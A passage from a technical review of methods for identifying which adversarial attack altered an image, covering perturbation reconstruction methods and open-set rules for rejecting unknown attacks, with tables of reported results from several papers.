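Nicholson and Emanuele used two standard signal-processing methods to reconstruct the image, neither of which needs training on attacks. The first is JPEG compression, which divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the weights, usually more coarsely for the finer patterns. The weights for faint, fine detail tend to round to zero, which often removes much of an adversarial perturbation.

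This rounding also causes the reconstruction error. If JPEG rounds a weight to the nearest 10 and the attack raises that weight from 22 to 23, JPEG stores 20, so the residual is 3, of which the attack contributed only 1. If the attack instead raises a weight from 24 to 26, JPEG stores 30 and the residual is −4, although the true change was +2. An unattacked image with a weight of 22 also leaves a residual of 2, because JPEG stores that weight as 20.

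The second method, compressed sensing, keeps a random subset of the pixels. It then looks for a small number of wave patterns whose weighted sum matches those pixels, and rebuilds the whole image from that sum.

For the test, Nicholson and Emanuele attacked photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used four attacks (FGSM, L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and Square) at four size limits and treated each combination as a separate attack class, which gave 16 classes. A universal patch attack was the seventeenth. They kept only attacks that fooled the target model and used separate photographs for training and testing, with 52,283 images in the test set. They later added four smaller limits for L2 PGD, bringing the total to 21 classes.

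| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, 17 classes | Accuracy, 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 97.18% |
| Attacked image | 54.84% | not reported |
| JPEG residual, quality 75 | 85.05% | 72.11% |
| JPEG residual, quality 25 | 84.49% | not reported |
| Compressed-sensing residual | 55.39% | not reported |

These are averages over four training runs. Guessing among the 17 classes would give about 6%. The result for attacked images is the least certain, because its standard deviation across runs was almost 16 percentage points.

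When the true perturbation was unavailable, JPEG residuals recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy, and the quality setting made little difference. Compressed sensing recovered almost none of it, probably because rebuilding an image from a subset of its pixels loses more of the photograph's texture, which ends up in the residual.

The success of JPEG also shows that the attacked images contain enough evidence to reach 85%, because the JPEG residual can be computed from the attacked image alone. The network scored lower on attacked images because it did not learn to separate the perturbation from the photograph. It is unknown whether a better reconstruction could close the remaining gap to 99.4%, since some of the evidence may be impossible to separate from image content.

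Most errors involved attacks with small size limits, especially L2 PGD, so Nicholson and Emanuele added L2 limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the original 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.25 changes each colour value by about a sixth of a brightness level on average. The network given true perturbations could still tell these classes apart almost perfectly, while the one given JPEG residuals misclassified L2 PGD at all but the largest limits.

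So even a very faint perturbation can identify the attack and its size limit, and the weak step is separating the perturbation from the photograph. However, the new classes differed only in the size limit, which also made them harder to tell apart. An analyst who needed only the name of the algorithm would probably have lost less accuracy.

Nicholson and Emanuele checked whether the classifier could have used shortcuts. The images did not group by attack on measures of image quality, though they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a shortcut based on quality. The attacks they compared also pushed the model towards similar wrong labels. They used one undefended source model and no benign images, and left unknown attacks for future work.

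### A reconstructor trained to expose attacks

JPEG applies the same rounding rules to every image. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, instead trained a neural network to reconstruct the clean image. The main parts of their system, REDRL, are a reconstructor and a classifier. The reconstructor turns the attacked image x' into x̂, an estimate of the clean image. The classifier uses the residual and x' to identify the attack or label the image clean.

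Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

- The pixel loss is the average absolute difference between x̂ and the clean image x.
- The feature loss compares x̂ and x through the internal activations of a separate image network.
- The classification loss rises when a fixed image classifier no longer gives x̂ the label it gave x.
- The attack-recognition loss rises when REDRL names the wrong attack, and adjusts the reconstructor as well as the attack classifier.

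The first three losses require the clean image, which is available during training but not after deployment. The reconstructor has no direct connection from its input to its output, because that connection could carry the perturbation into x̂.

Souri and colleagues tested REDRL on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images of 200 kinds of object. They attacked four source models on each dataset. Their patch attack is unusual because it stays within an L-infinity limit, which makes it faint. The table shows the percentage of each class that the classifier recognized when given the attacked image alone, the image with the residual r, and the image with the true δ.

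| Class | CIFAR-10: x' | x' and r | x' and δ | Tiny ImageNet: x' | x' and r | x' and δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| CW, L2 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 | 96.4 |
| CW, L-infinity | 33.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 24.2 | 57.7 | 92.7 |
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
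| All | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10 the residual was as useful as the true perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet overall accuracy was ten points lower with the residual because of the two CW attacks, where accuracy fell from 96.4% to 66.3% for the L2 version and from 92.7% to 57.7% for the L-infinity version.

Souri and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets partly to Tiny ImageNet's greater variety, which makes clean images harder to model. They also note that their image classifiers were much less accurate on it (about 65–68%, against 94–96% on CIFAR-10) and so gave the reconstructor poorer guidance.

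Poor reconstruction affected the recognition of some attacks more than others. On Tiny ImageNet, the four image classifiers correctly labelled only 26–38% of the PGD images that REDRL had reconstructed and 32–40% of the reconstructed L2 CW images. Yet REDRL recognized 99.9% of the PGD attacks and only 66.3% of the L2 CW attacks. A PGD perturbation is usually stronger and more regular than a CW perturbation, so its pattern can remain detectable despite a reconstruction error that would hide a CW perturbation.

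The residual scored higher than the true perturbation by more than a fraction of a point in two cases, DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet and L-infinity CW on CIFAR-10. The residual cannot have added information, because REDRL computes it from x', which the classifier had in both conditions. A more likely explanation is the attack-recognition loss, which trains the reconstructor to produce residuals that are easy to classify, whether or not they match δ. A high score therefore doesn't show that REDRL recovered the perturbation accurately.

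Souri and colleagues also trained REDRL with only the pixel and attack-recognition losses. This version reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet, so the other two losses added less than four points on each. On Tiny ImageNet, the extra losses improved both CW scores but reduced the DeepFool score from 87.1% to 75.3%. They may have moved the boundary between these similar attacks as well as producing cleaner residuals.

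### A denoiser that preserves the attack's effect

A reconstruction with a small pixel error can still contain the attack. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* shows this with a denoiser trained only to match the clean pixels. A classifier gave the denoised and clean images the same label in 42.8% of cases, presumably because the denoiser often left enough of δ in the image to fool the classifier.

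The paper's own method, CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising), adds two requirements during training. A classifier should give the reconstruction x̂ the same label as the clean image x. It should also give x + r, the clean image with the residual added, the same label as the attacked image x'. The residual must therefore reproduce the attack's effect as well as resemble δ. Training also uses cropped and recombined images, so that the denoiser learns to handle attacks in varied surroundings.

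The tests used 28,000 ImageNet images attacked with FGSM, PGD and CW on five source models. They compared CDD-RED with the pixel-only denoiser and with Denoised Smoothing, a defence method that had a large error on CIFAR-10, as noted above.

| | Pixel-only | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reconstruction error (L2) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| x̂ has the same label as x | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
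| x + r has the same label as x' | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

The pixel-only denoiser had the smallest error, but the labels on its reconstructions were by far the worst. CDD-RED's residuals were best at reproducing the attack, but its error was 40% larger than the pixel-only denoiser's. This extra error goes into the residual, which may matter for attribution because a classifier of attacks needs the pattern of δ. A residual can fool an image model the same way the attack does without preserving that pattern in detail.

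The paper also tests a simpler method, running PGD on the attacked image to push it back towards its true label. This requires the analyst to know the true label and choose a size limit for the perturbation. It restored the label in 83–99.8% of cases, but the resulting images were further from the clean ones than the attacked images had been. Adding the estimated perturbation to a clean image reproduced the attack's effect only 5–7% of the time. PGD had cancelled the original perturbation's effect by adding a second perturbation, without removing the original.

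An appendix proposes a way to identify an attack with CDD-RED:

1. Denoise the attacked image to get x̂ and the residual r.
2. Treat x̂ as a clean image and attack it with every known combination of algorithm and source model.
3. Denoise each of these new images and compute its residual.
4. Choose the known attack whose residual points in the direction most similar to r, using cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size.

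The appendix gives one example and no accuracy figure. The new attack was PGD computed on AlexNet, a source model absent from the known set, and the method matched it to PGD on VGG19. The match is sensible because the algorithm is the same and, of the known models, VGG19 has the design most similar to AlexNet's.

This approach could help with unknown attacks because it identifies the closest known attack. But as described it always chooses one, so recognizing an attack as unknown would require a minimum similarity. It also needs a working copy of every known attack and source model. It may struggle with attacks that rely heavily on chance, because two runs of Square on the same photograph can place their blocks differently, so the residuals might not match even when the algorithm does.

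### Recovery with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that it will find the right perturbation. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, prove that exact recovery is possible under certain conditions. They build two dictionaries, or collections of examples. One contains clean training images, grouped by what they show. The other contains perturbations computed on those images, grouped by image class and by the norm of the attack (L1, L2 or L-infinity). The method then looks for weights that rebuild the attacked image from both:

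x' = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ

Here Dₛ is the dictionary of clean images, Dₐ is the dictionary of perturbations, and cₛ and cₐ are their weights. Many combinations may fit the input, so the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of L2 norms across the groups of weights. This favours combinations that use few groups. Ideally, only one group of images and one group of perturbations have nonzero weights, and these identify the content of the image and the type of attack.

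Suppose images have three pixels, every clean image of one class is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), and one type of attack always adds a multiple of (0, 1, 1). The attacked image (5, 6, 1) is then 5 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). No other combination of these two patterns produces it, so the perturbation is exactly (0, 1, 1). The method would also exactly recover a perturbation a thousand times weaker, because the reconstruction error is zero.

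Real photographs do not fit a pattern so neatly. If an unattacked image of the same class is (5, 5.5, 0.5), its extra detail is half of (0, 1, 1), and the method would wrongly classify it as a weak attack.

The main theorem gives a sufficient condition for finding the right image class and attack type:

γ < θ

Both quantities are generalized angles. The covering radius γ is small when the examples from the correct groups are spread well across the images those groups can produce. The distance θ is large when all the other examples point in clearly different directions. The guarantee therefore requires good examples of the right class and attack, and no close matches among the other examples. Its condition does not include the size of the perturbation.

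The proof assumes that the attack is of a single type and adds δ to the image, that the clean image is a combination of training images from its class, and that δ is a combination of the stored perturbations. Thaker and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that common networks behave linearly within small regions. If a training image of the same class lies in the same region as the clean image, the gradients at the two images are closely related. This argument is weaker for L-infinity attacks, which keep only the gradient's signs, because when one gradient is a combination of others, its signs are not necessarily a combination of theirs.

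The experiments used the MNIST digits and photographs of 38 faces under varied lighting, two datasets that suit these assumptions fairly well. There were three types of PGD attack, so guessing would identify the correct type 33% of the time.

| | Faces | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the image | 96.3% | 82.8% |
| Attack type, average | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| L-infinity | 52% | 73.2% |
| L2 | 76% | 46% |
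| L1 | 39% | 36.6% |

The method was much better at identifying the image than the attack. For L1 attacks, it was barely better than guessing, even on simple images. On MNIST, stronger perturbations made the attack type easier to identify but the digit harder. The theorem shows that small perturbations can be recovered in principle, but these results suggest its conditions rarely hold closely enough for reliable attribution.

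### Diffusion models

Newer defences reconstruct images with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two versions of this technique, which is called purification. In one, the defender adds enough noise to the attacked image to swamp the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise. In the other, the model runs the whole generation process, guided by the attacked image at every step.

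Either version could supply the reconstruction x̂, but both are meant for defence, which only requires a classifier to label the result correctly. Attribution requires a reconstruction close to the original photograph, because any difference between the two goes into the residual. Noise strong enough to hide the perturbation also hides equally faint detail in the photograph, and the model has to generate a replacement. The generated skin or grass may look natural but still differ from the original. An analyst could average several reconstructions to reduce the random part of this error, but this would not correct detail that the model consistently gets wrong.

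### What happens to an unknown attack

A reconstructor trained on known attacks can mishandle an unknown one in several ways. It may fail to remove the perturbation, leaving a nearly empty residual that makes the image seem benign. It may remove only the parts that resemble attacks from its training, which makes the unknown attack look like a known one. Or it may alter the photograph itself and fill the residual with image content. The residual is likely to look unfamiliar only in the last case, and even then it reflects the reconstructor's mistake more than the attack.

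CDD-RED was tested on several attacks that its training did not include. The figures for known attacks come from the main test above.

| Attack | x̂ has the same label as x | x + r has the same label as x' |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature Attack | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 97.5% | 37.5% |

The good result on AutoAttack is unsurprising because that collection includes variants of PGD. Feature Attack instead makes a network's internal representation of one image resemble that of another. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves between pixels rather than how much each pixel changes. On both of these attacks, CDD-RED usually restored the correct label but was much worse at recovering a perturbation with the original effect.

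These two results are compatible if the denoiser splits the perturbation. Suppose half of δ stays in the reconstruction and half goes into the residual. Each half may be too weak to fool the classifier, so the denoiser appears to have worked even though the residual contains only part of the perturbation. This outcome would satisfy a defender, but an analyst relying on the residual would not know that the evidence was incomplete.

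The dictionary method of Thaker and colleagues assigns every unknown attack to a known type, because it can describe a perturbation only as a combination of stored ones. They tested three unseen attacks on MNIST and counted an answer as correct if the norm was right. Accuracy was 79.0% for an L-infinity attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, and 60.4% and 57.8% for two L2 attacks, one of them CW. These scores are higher than those for PGD attacks with the same norms. The method can therefore place a new attack in a broad family, but it cannot detect that the algorithm is new.

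JPEG avoids one of these risks because it is not trained on known attacks. However, its residual contains only what the rounding changes, so a perturbation that varies slowly across the image may pass through compression almost intact and leave little trace in the residual.

A fair open-set test must therefore exclude the unknown attack from the training data of both the reconstructor and the classifier. If the reconstructor has already learned to isolate that attack, the classifier receives a much cleaner residual than it would in a real investigation, and the test will overestimate how well the system recognizes unseen attacks.

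## Methods for rejecting attacks outside the known list

A neural network can turn a residual, or the attacked image itself, into an attack signature, a list of numbers that should be similar for inputs attacked in the same way. The network's last layer converts the signature into one score for each known attack. A rejection rule uses the signature or the scores to determine whether the system outputs the best match or "unknown".

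Analysts have no examples of unknown attacks, so they cannot fit a rejection rule to them. Every rule therefore depends on an assumption about where the signatures of unknown attacks will fall, and fails for attacks whose signatures fall elsewhere. Most of these rules come from object recognition, where a new class often looks quite different from the known ones, but two attack algorithms may differ only in a few faint pixel changes.

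### Thresholds on probabilities and logits

The classifier's last layer gives each known attack a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a system is trained to recognize PGD, CW and FGSM, and an image gives them logits of 5, 2 and 1. The three powers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so PGD gets 148.4/158.5, or 94%. The simplest rejection rule labels an attack unknown if the highest probability is below a set minimum. With a minimum of 80%, this system would name PGD.

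The rule assumes that an unknown attack will resemble several known attacks about equally, which would spread the probability among them. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) tested this assumption with a network trained on handwritten digits. They showed it characters from Devanagari, an Indian script, and it gave most of them a high probability of being a particular digit. With a threshold that let through only 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly identified only 8% of the digits.

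Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, −1 and −2 give PGD the same 94%, though the match is much weaker. A maximum-logit rule accounts for the strength of the match by thresholding the top logit itself, which is 5 in the earlier example and 2 in this one. The energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, behaves similarly, with values of 5.07 and 2.07.

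These two rules assume that unknown attacks produce weak responses. Object classifiers often respond weakly to unfamiliar objects, but an attack classifier may respond just as weakly to a familiar attack at low strength. If the analyst raises the threshold to catch new algorithms, the system will probably start rejecting low-strength PGD attacks too.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a trained classifier without retraining it. The method has a preparation stage and a testing stage:

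1. For each class, average the logits of the training inputs that the network classified correctly. This gives the class mean, a typical pattern of logits.
2. Measure how far each of those inputs lies from its class mean. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new input, measure the distance to the means of its top-scoring classes, and use each class's curve to convert that distance into a number between 0 and 1.
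4. Reduce the logits of those classes accordingly, and give everything removed to the "unknown" output.
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits, including the new one.

The system rejects the input if "unknown" comes out on top or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The Weibull curve has the form

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − t)/λ)^κ)

for distances d above a starting point t, and the fit sets t, λ and κ. If t = 3, λ = 1 and κ = 2, a distance of 3.5 gives 0.22 and a distance of 5 gives 0.98. The value therefore climbs quickly just beyond the edge of the training examples. OpenMax keeps the following share of the logit of the class ranked i:

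1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(d)

Here α is the number of top classes it revises. This formula follows the paper's explanation rather than the published version, which has 1 − F(d) in place of F(d) and would penalize typical inputs most.

Suppose the image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 lies so far from the PGD mean that OpenMax keeps only 30% of the PGD logit. For simplicity, the other two logits stay unchanged.

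| | PGD | CW | FGSM | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 94% | 5% | 2% | none |
| Revised logit | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| OpenMax probability | 9% | 15% | 6% | 69% |

A confident identification of PGD has become a rejection. The 30% is illustrative, since with three classes the published weighting removes at most two-thirds of the top logit. Even at that limit, "unknown" would get about 65%.

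In the second case, the system's known classes are benign images, PGD and FGSM. An unknown attack changes a photograph so slightly that its signature is almost the same as an unattacked photograph's. OpenMax therefore keeps 98% of the benign logit.

| | Benign | PGD | FGSM | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 94% | 5% | 2% | none |
| Revised logit | 4.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
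| OpenMax probability | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The system passes the image as benign with 92% confidence because OpenMax relies on unknown attacks falling far from every class mean, and this one falls close to the benign mean. Adjusting the threshold would not solve this, because any setting that rejects the image would also reject genuine photographs at the same distance from that mean.

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, since it can accept inputs only within a bounded distance of the class means. The proof does not rule out accepting an unknown attack within that distance. They acknowledge the same weakness in object recognition. If an attacker makes the network classify a hammerhead shark as a great white shark, OpenMax will not detect the attack, because the two classes have similar patterns of logits.

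Bendale and Boult's main test used a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object. The test set combined 50,000 images of those objects with 15,000 images of other objects and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people find meaningless but networks classify with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of the test, reasoning that the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. They show a single example, in which OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead that had been altered to be classified as "scuba diver". After the image was slightly blurred, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 79%.

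OpenMax may be weaker for attributing attacks than for recognizing objects because there are fewer classes. In the 1,000-class network, an unusual input can be detected from any of the 999 logits other than the predicted class's. A classifier of three attacks has only two other logits, so an unknown attack can match a known pattern by accident. Analysts could avoid this problem by measuring distances between the signatures themselves, which usually contain many more numbers.

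### Distances, densities and likelihood ratios

Distance rules reject any input that is too far from every known attack. A common version measures the distance to one typical signature, or prototype, stored for each known attack. Another measures the distance to the nearest training examples. Both rely on unknown attacks falling outside the known clusters.

An ordinary distance treats every number in the signature alike, even if some vary far more than others. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures each difference relative to the normal spread of the class. Suppose PGD signatures have two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A signature that differs from the mean by 5 in the first number and 3 in the second has a Mahalanobis distance of about 5.0. If the differences are 3 and 5 instead, the ordinary distance is the same, but the Mahalanobis distance is only about 3.2.

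Density rules do not require a class to form a single cluster. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training signature and sums the heights of the bumps at the new signature. This could help with a class such as PGD, whose L-infinity version leaves traces like those of FGSM while its L2 version resembles CW. The mean of the combined class may lie in a gap between the two versions, where a distance rule would accept an unknown attack but a density rule would reject it.

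Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared four rules on the same signatures from encrypted network traffic. Their system had to reject traffic from three applications it had never seen. The last column shows the share of unknown traffic that each rule let through when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known traffic.

| Rule | AUROC | Unknown traffic accepted |
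|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.855 | 56% |
| Energy score | 0.896 | 36% |
| Nearest prototype | 0.929 | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 33% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that distance rules beat softmax thresholds. Their table supports this, but the energy score, which uses only the logits, did about as well as the distance rules on the last measure. The results varied by around ten percentage points between training runs, so the differences among the bottom three rules mean little. Even the best rule accepted about a third of the unknown traffic.

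A likelihood ratio compares two densities:

s(z) = log(p_known(z) / p_background(z))

Here z is the signature, p_known is its density among known attacks, and p_background is its density in a broad reference collection, such as signatures of unattacked photographs. The comparison helps because a low p_known may only mean that the photograph has an unusual texture. If that texture makes the signature ten times rarer in both collections, the factor of ten cancels in the ratio.

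Suppose a signature is a single number. The known attacks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the background follows a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 4. The known density is 2.5 times the background density at a distance of 1 from the centre, but 0.6 times the background density at a distance of 2. A rule that requires the known density to be higher would accept a signature at distance 1 and reject one at distance 2.

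The rule assumes that an unknown attack looks more like the background than like the known attacks. Very faint attacks probably meet this assumption, since their signatures resemble those of unattacked photographs. The rule could then correctly exclude every known attack and still leave the analyst unable to tell whether an attack occurred.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Meets Unknown* that all these rules work poorly when an unknown class overlaps a known one. They instead add random noise to the trained classifier's weights and measure how much its average prediction shifts, because the shift tends to be larger for known inputs than for unknown ones. They acknowledge that overlap weakens this signal too, and add two more classifiers to sort the doubtful inputs. They also chose their settings using examples from the unknown classes, which an analyst facing a new attack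 would not have.

### Training for low confidence on unknowns

The network can learn to respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs if its training includes some attacks that it does not have to identify. Dhamija and colleagues object to the obvious approach of putting these attacks into an "other" class, arguing that it forces the network to group all unknown inputs in one region of signature space, however little they have in common.

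Their entropic loss has no "other" class. Inputs from known classes get the usual loss, which falls as the correct class gains probability. For an extra input, the loss is

−(1/C) · (log S₁ + log S₂ + … + log S_C)

where C is the number of known classes and S₁ to S_C are their softmax probabilities. This is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. If an extra attack produced logits of 5, 2 and 1, the loss would be 2.40, and if it produced three equal logits the loss would be 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network towards an even split, which a softmax threshold can detect.

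A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also controls the length of the feature vector from which the network computes the logits. It pushes this length towards zero for extra inputs and above a chosen minimum for known ones. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unknown inputs already tend to produce shorter vectors, and the loss increases this difference.

They tested both losses on a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, using handwritten letters as the extra inputs for the first and photographs from some of the CIFAR-100 categories for the second. The table gives the percentage of known inputs that the system accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unknown ones.

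| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Ordinary softmax | "Other" class | Entropic | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8 | 75 | 96 | 97 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Other CIFAR-100 categories | 23 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 46 | 48 | 43 | 51 |

The improvement was large on Devanagari but modest on photographs, and on house numbers the entropic loss did worse than ordinary softmax. Multiplying the softmax probability by the length of the feature vector raised the two Objectosphere results for photographs to 43% and 55%.

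The choice of extra inputs matters. Training with letters helped the digit classifier reject photographs, but training with photographs did not help it reject letters. Dhamija and colleagues explain that letters resemble digits, so the network learns from them where the digit classes end. For an attack classifier, the equivalent would be close variants of the known attacks, such as PGD with a different loss function. Random noise would probably be too easy to distinguish from the known attacks.

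The approach assumes that future attacks will resemble the extra attacks, or at least lie further from the known classes than the extra attacks do. It also makes fair testing harder, because attacks in the extra set are no longer unseen.

### Simulated unknowns

A developer without suitable extra inputs can create them. Some object-recognition systems blend the features of known classes, while others train a generative network to produce unfamiliar examples. The classifier then learns tighter boundaries around the known classes. This assumes that real unknowns will lie near the simulated ones, and Zhao and colleagues caution that they may not.

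The most closely related established practice to open-set attack attribution is tracing synthetic images to the software that generated them, where the classes also differ in traces that people cannot see. In *Progressive Open Space Expansion for Open-Set Model Attribution*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduce POSE, which simulates unknown generators using tiny networks of two convolutional layers. Each network reproduces an image from a known generator almost exactly, but leaves a slightly different trace.

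POSE adds one of these networks in each round of training. A diversity term in the loss pushes the new network's images away from those of an earlier network and towards the known images, but stops them from overlapping completely with the known ones. Without this term, the networks tend to produce nearly the same trace. Each simulated image gets a label linked to the generator it started from, rather than going into a single "unknown" class, because it still carries part of that generator's trace.

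A common technique in object recognition trains a network to reconstruct known images and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unknown class. Yang and colleagues rejected this simpler technique for synthetic images, arguing that the traces are "too subtle to be thresholded". The same objection applies at least as strongly to adversarial perturbations, since a denoiser's own error can exceed the perturbation.

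The objection does not apply to the pattern within a residual. REDRL and the JPEG method classify that pattern, and a rejection rule can use the resulting signature.

Training a new image generator is expensive, but a developer can easily produce new attacks by recombining the parts that Sheatsley and colleagues listed. Attack attribution may therefore not need simulated traces. Using a POSE-style network to alter an adversarial perturbation might also stop it from fooling the target model, in which case the attribution system would be learning from attacks that don't work.

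### What carries over from synthetic images

In *BOSC*, Wang, Tondi and Barni (2024) borrow from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to react to a hidden trigger. They assign a cartoon image to each known type of generator and blend these cartoons faintly into some of the training images. The correct label becomes an extra class if the cartoon matches the image's generator, and otherwise remains the generator.

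To test a new image, the system blends in each cartoon in turn. If the image came from a known generator, the matching cartoon should activate the special class. No cartoon should match an image from an unknown generator. This assumes that the network reacts only to the full trace of a known generator, not to a partial resemblance. Wang and colleagues report that BOSC outperformed every method they compared it with.

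BOSC also worked well on processed images, because the system adds the cartoon after any compression or resizing, so neither can damage it. Attack attribution would benefit less, since JPEG compression can remove much of an adversarial perturbation. Blending could also make the perturbation harder to detect, because a cartoon blended in at 10% strength adds up to 25 brightness levels to a pixel and reduces a perturbation of 8 levels to 7.2. Adding the triggers to the residual would probably work better.

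*Proto-LeakNet* passes a face image through the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adds small amounts of noise, and builds a signature from the results. It identifies known generators by distance to learned prototypes and separates them from unseen ones using kernel density estimation on the signatures. The density step should work on attack signatures without modification. The encoder is riskier because it reduces each image to 4,096 numbers, which keep the main content but may lose a faint perturbation.

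The two fields differ most in how stable their traces are. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can recover a generator's fingerprint by averaging the noise in many of its images. Most adversarial perturbations would largely cancel out if averaged this way, because FGSM and PGD follow a gradient that changes with every photograph. The exception is a universal perturbation, which an attacker adds unchanged to many images.

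Some testing practices from generator attribution carry over to attack attribution. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark with 15 known classes (one for real photographs and 14 for generators) and 53 unknown generators. They included real photographs from collections absent from the training data and required the system to label them as real, not as unknown. A test of attack attribution needs the same check, because otherwise a system could seem good at rejecting new attacks when it is only rejecting images from unfamiliar cameras.

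The two groups also define a new class differently. Yang and colleagues treat a generator as unknown even if it differs from a known one only in its random training seed, whereas Wang and colleagues assign such a generator to its known architecture. Researchers attributing attacks must similarly decide whether PGD with an unfamiliar step size counts as a new attack.

### Which rules have faced adversarial attacks

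| Method | Unknown inputs in the tests |
|---|---|
| OpenMax (Bendale and Boult) | Other kinds of object, fooling images |
| Entropic and Objectosphere losses (Dhamija and colleagues) | Written characters, photographs, house numbers |
| Softmax, energy and distance rules (Sharma and colleagues) | Other network applications |
| POSE (Yang and colleagues) | Other image generators |
| BOSC (Wang and colleagues) | Other generator architectures |
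| *Proto-LeakNet* | Other generators of faces |

None of these unknown classes is an attack algorithm, so on this evidence every method in the table is only a candidate for attack attribution. Bendale and Boult's adversarial shark is a single example. Dhamija and colleagues used adversarial examples to train a rival method. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) compares softmax with OpenMax under attack, but robustness to an attack is different from recognizing that its algorithm is new. Attackers can also target the rejection score.

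### Does a better classifier reject better?

Sagar Vaze and colleagues argued in 2022 that a classifier that does well on known classes will also be good at rejecting unknown ones. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods rely on the idea that a well-performing classifier is usually more confident about known inputs than about unknown ones. If this held for attacks, developers could improve rejection just by improving accuracy on known attacks, which is much easier to measure.

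Wang and colleagues argue that a network trained to exploit every subtle difference between known synthetic image generators may overfit to them and do worse on new ones. They did not measure this effect, but the concern applies equally to attack traces.

Sharma and colleagues trained their network to pull signatures of the same class together and push different classes apart, expecting this to improve rejection. When they removed those training objectives, the AUROC of their prototype rule rose from 0.919 to 0.949, and the share of unknown traffic it accepted fell from 34% to 25%. Across five versions of the network, greater separation between known classes correlated with worse rejection (−0.88).

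They suggest a geometric explanation. Suppose signatures lie on a circle and the system accepts anything within 15 degrees of a class prototype. If the three prototypes sit at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the accepted zones overlap and cover 14% of the circle. If training spreads the prototypes evenly, the zones cover 25%, so an unknown input at a random position is more likely to be accepted as a known attack.

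Separation doesn't necessarily have this effect, though. If training also makes each class more compact, so that the system can limit acceptance to inputs within 5 degrees, the three zones cover only 8% of the circle. The correlation is weak evidence, since it comes from five networks that differed in other ways and has a p-value of about 0.05 to 0.08. It concerns the separation between classes, whereas the 2022 claim concerns accuracy, so both could be true.

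Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as a new variant of an aircraft. Among the unknown images that a classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, they measured the share that the rejection rule failed to reject. With a softmax threshold as the rule, replacing an older image network with a stronger one raised this share from 48% to 87%. The replacement also raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly, from 10% to 50%.

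This comparison weakens the 2022 claim less than it first appears to, because the older network correctly accepted so few known aircraft that it was hardly usable, and the two networks were probably not rejecting known images at the same rate. The result does show that strong features are no safeguard against an unknown class that closely resembles a known one. An average can hide this problem. On bird photographs in the same work, a softmax threshold accepted 16% of all unknown images but 44% of those with high confidence.

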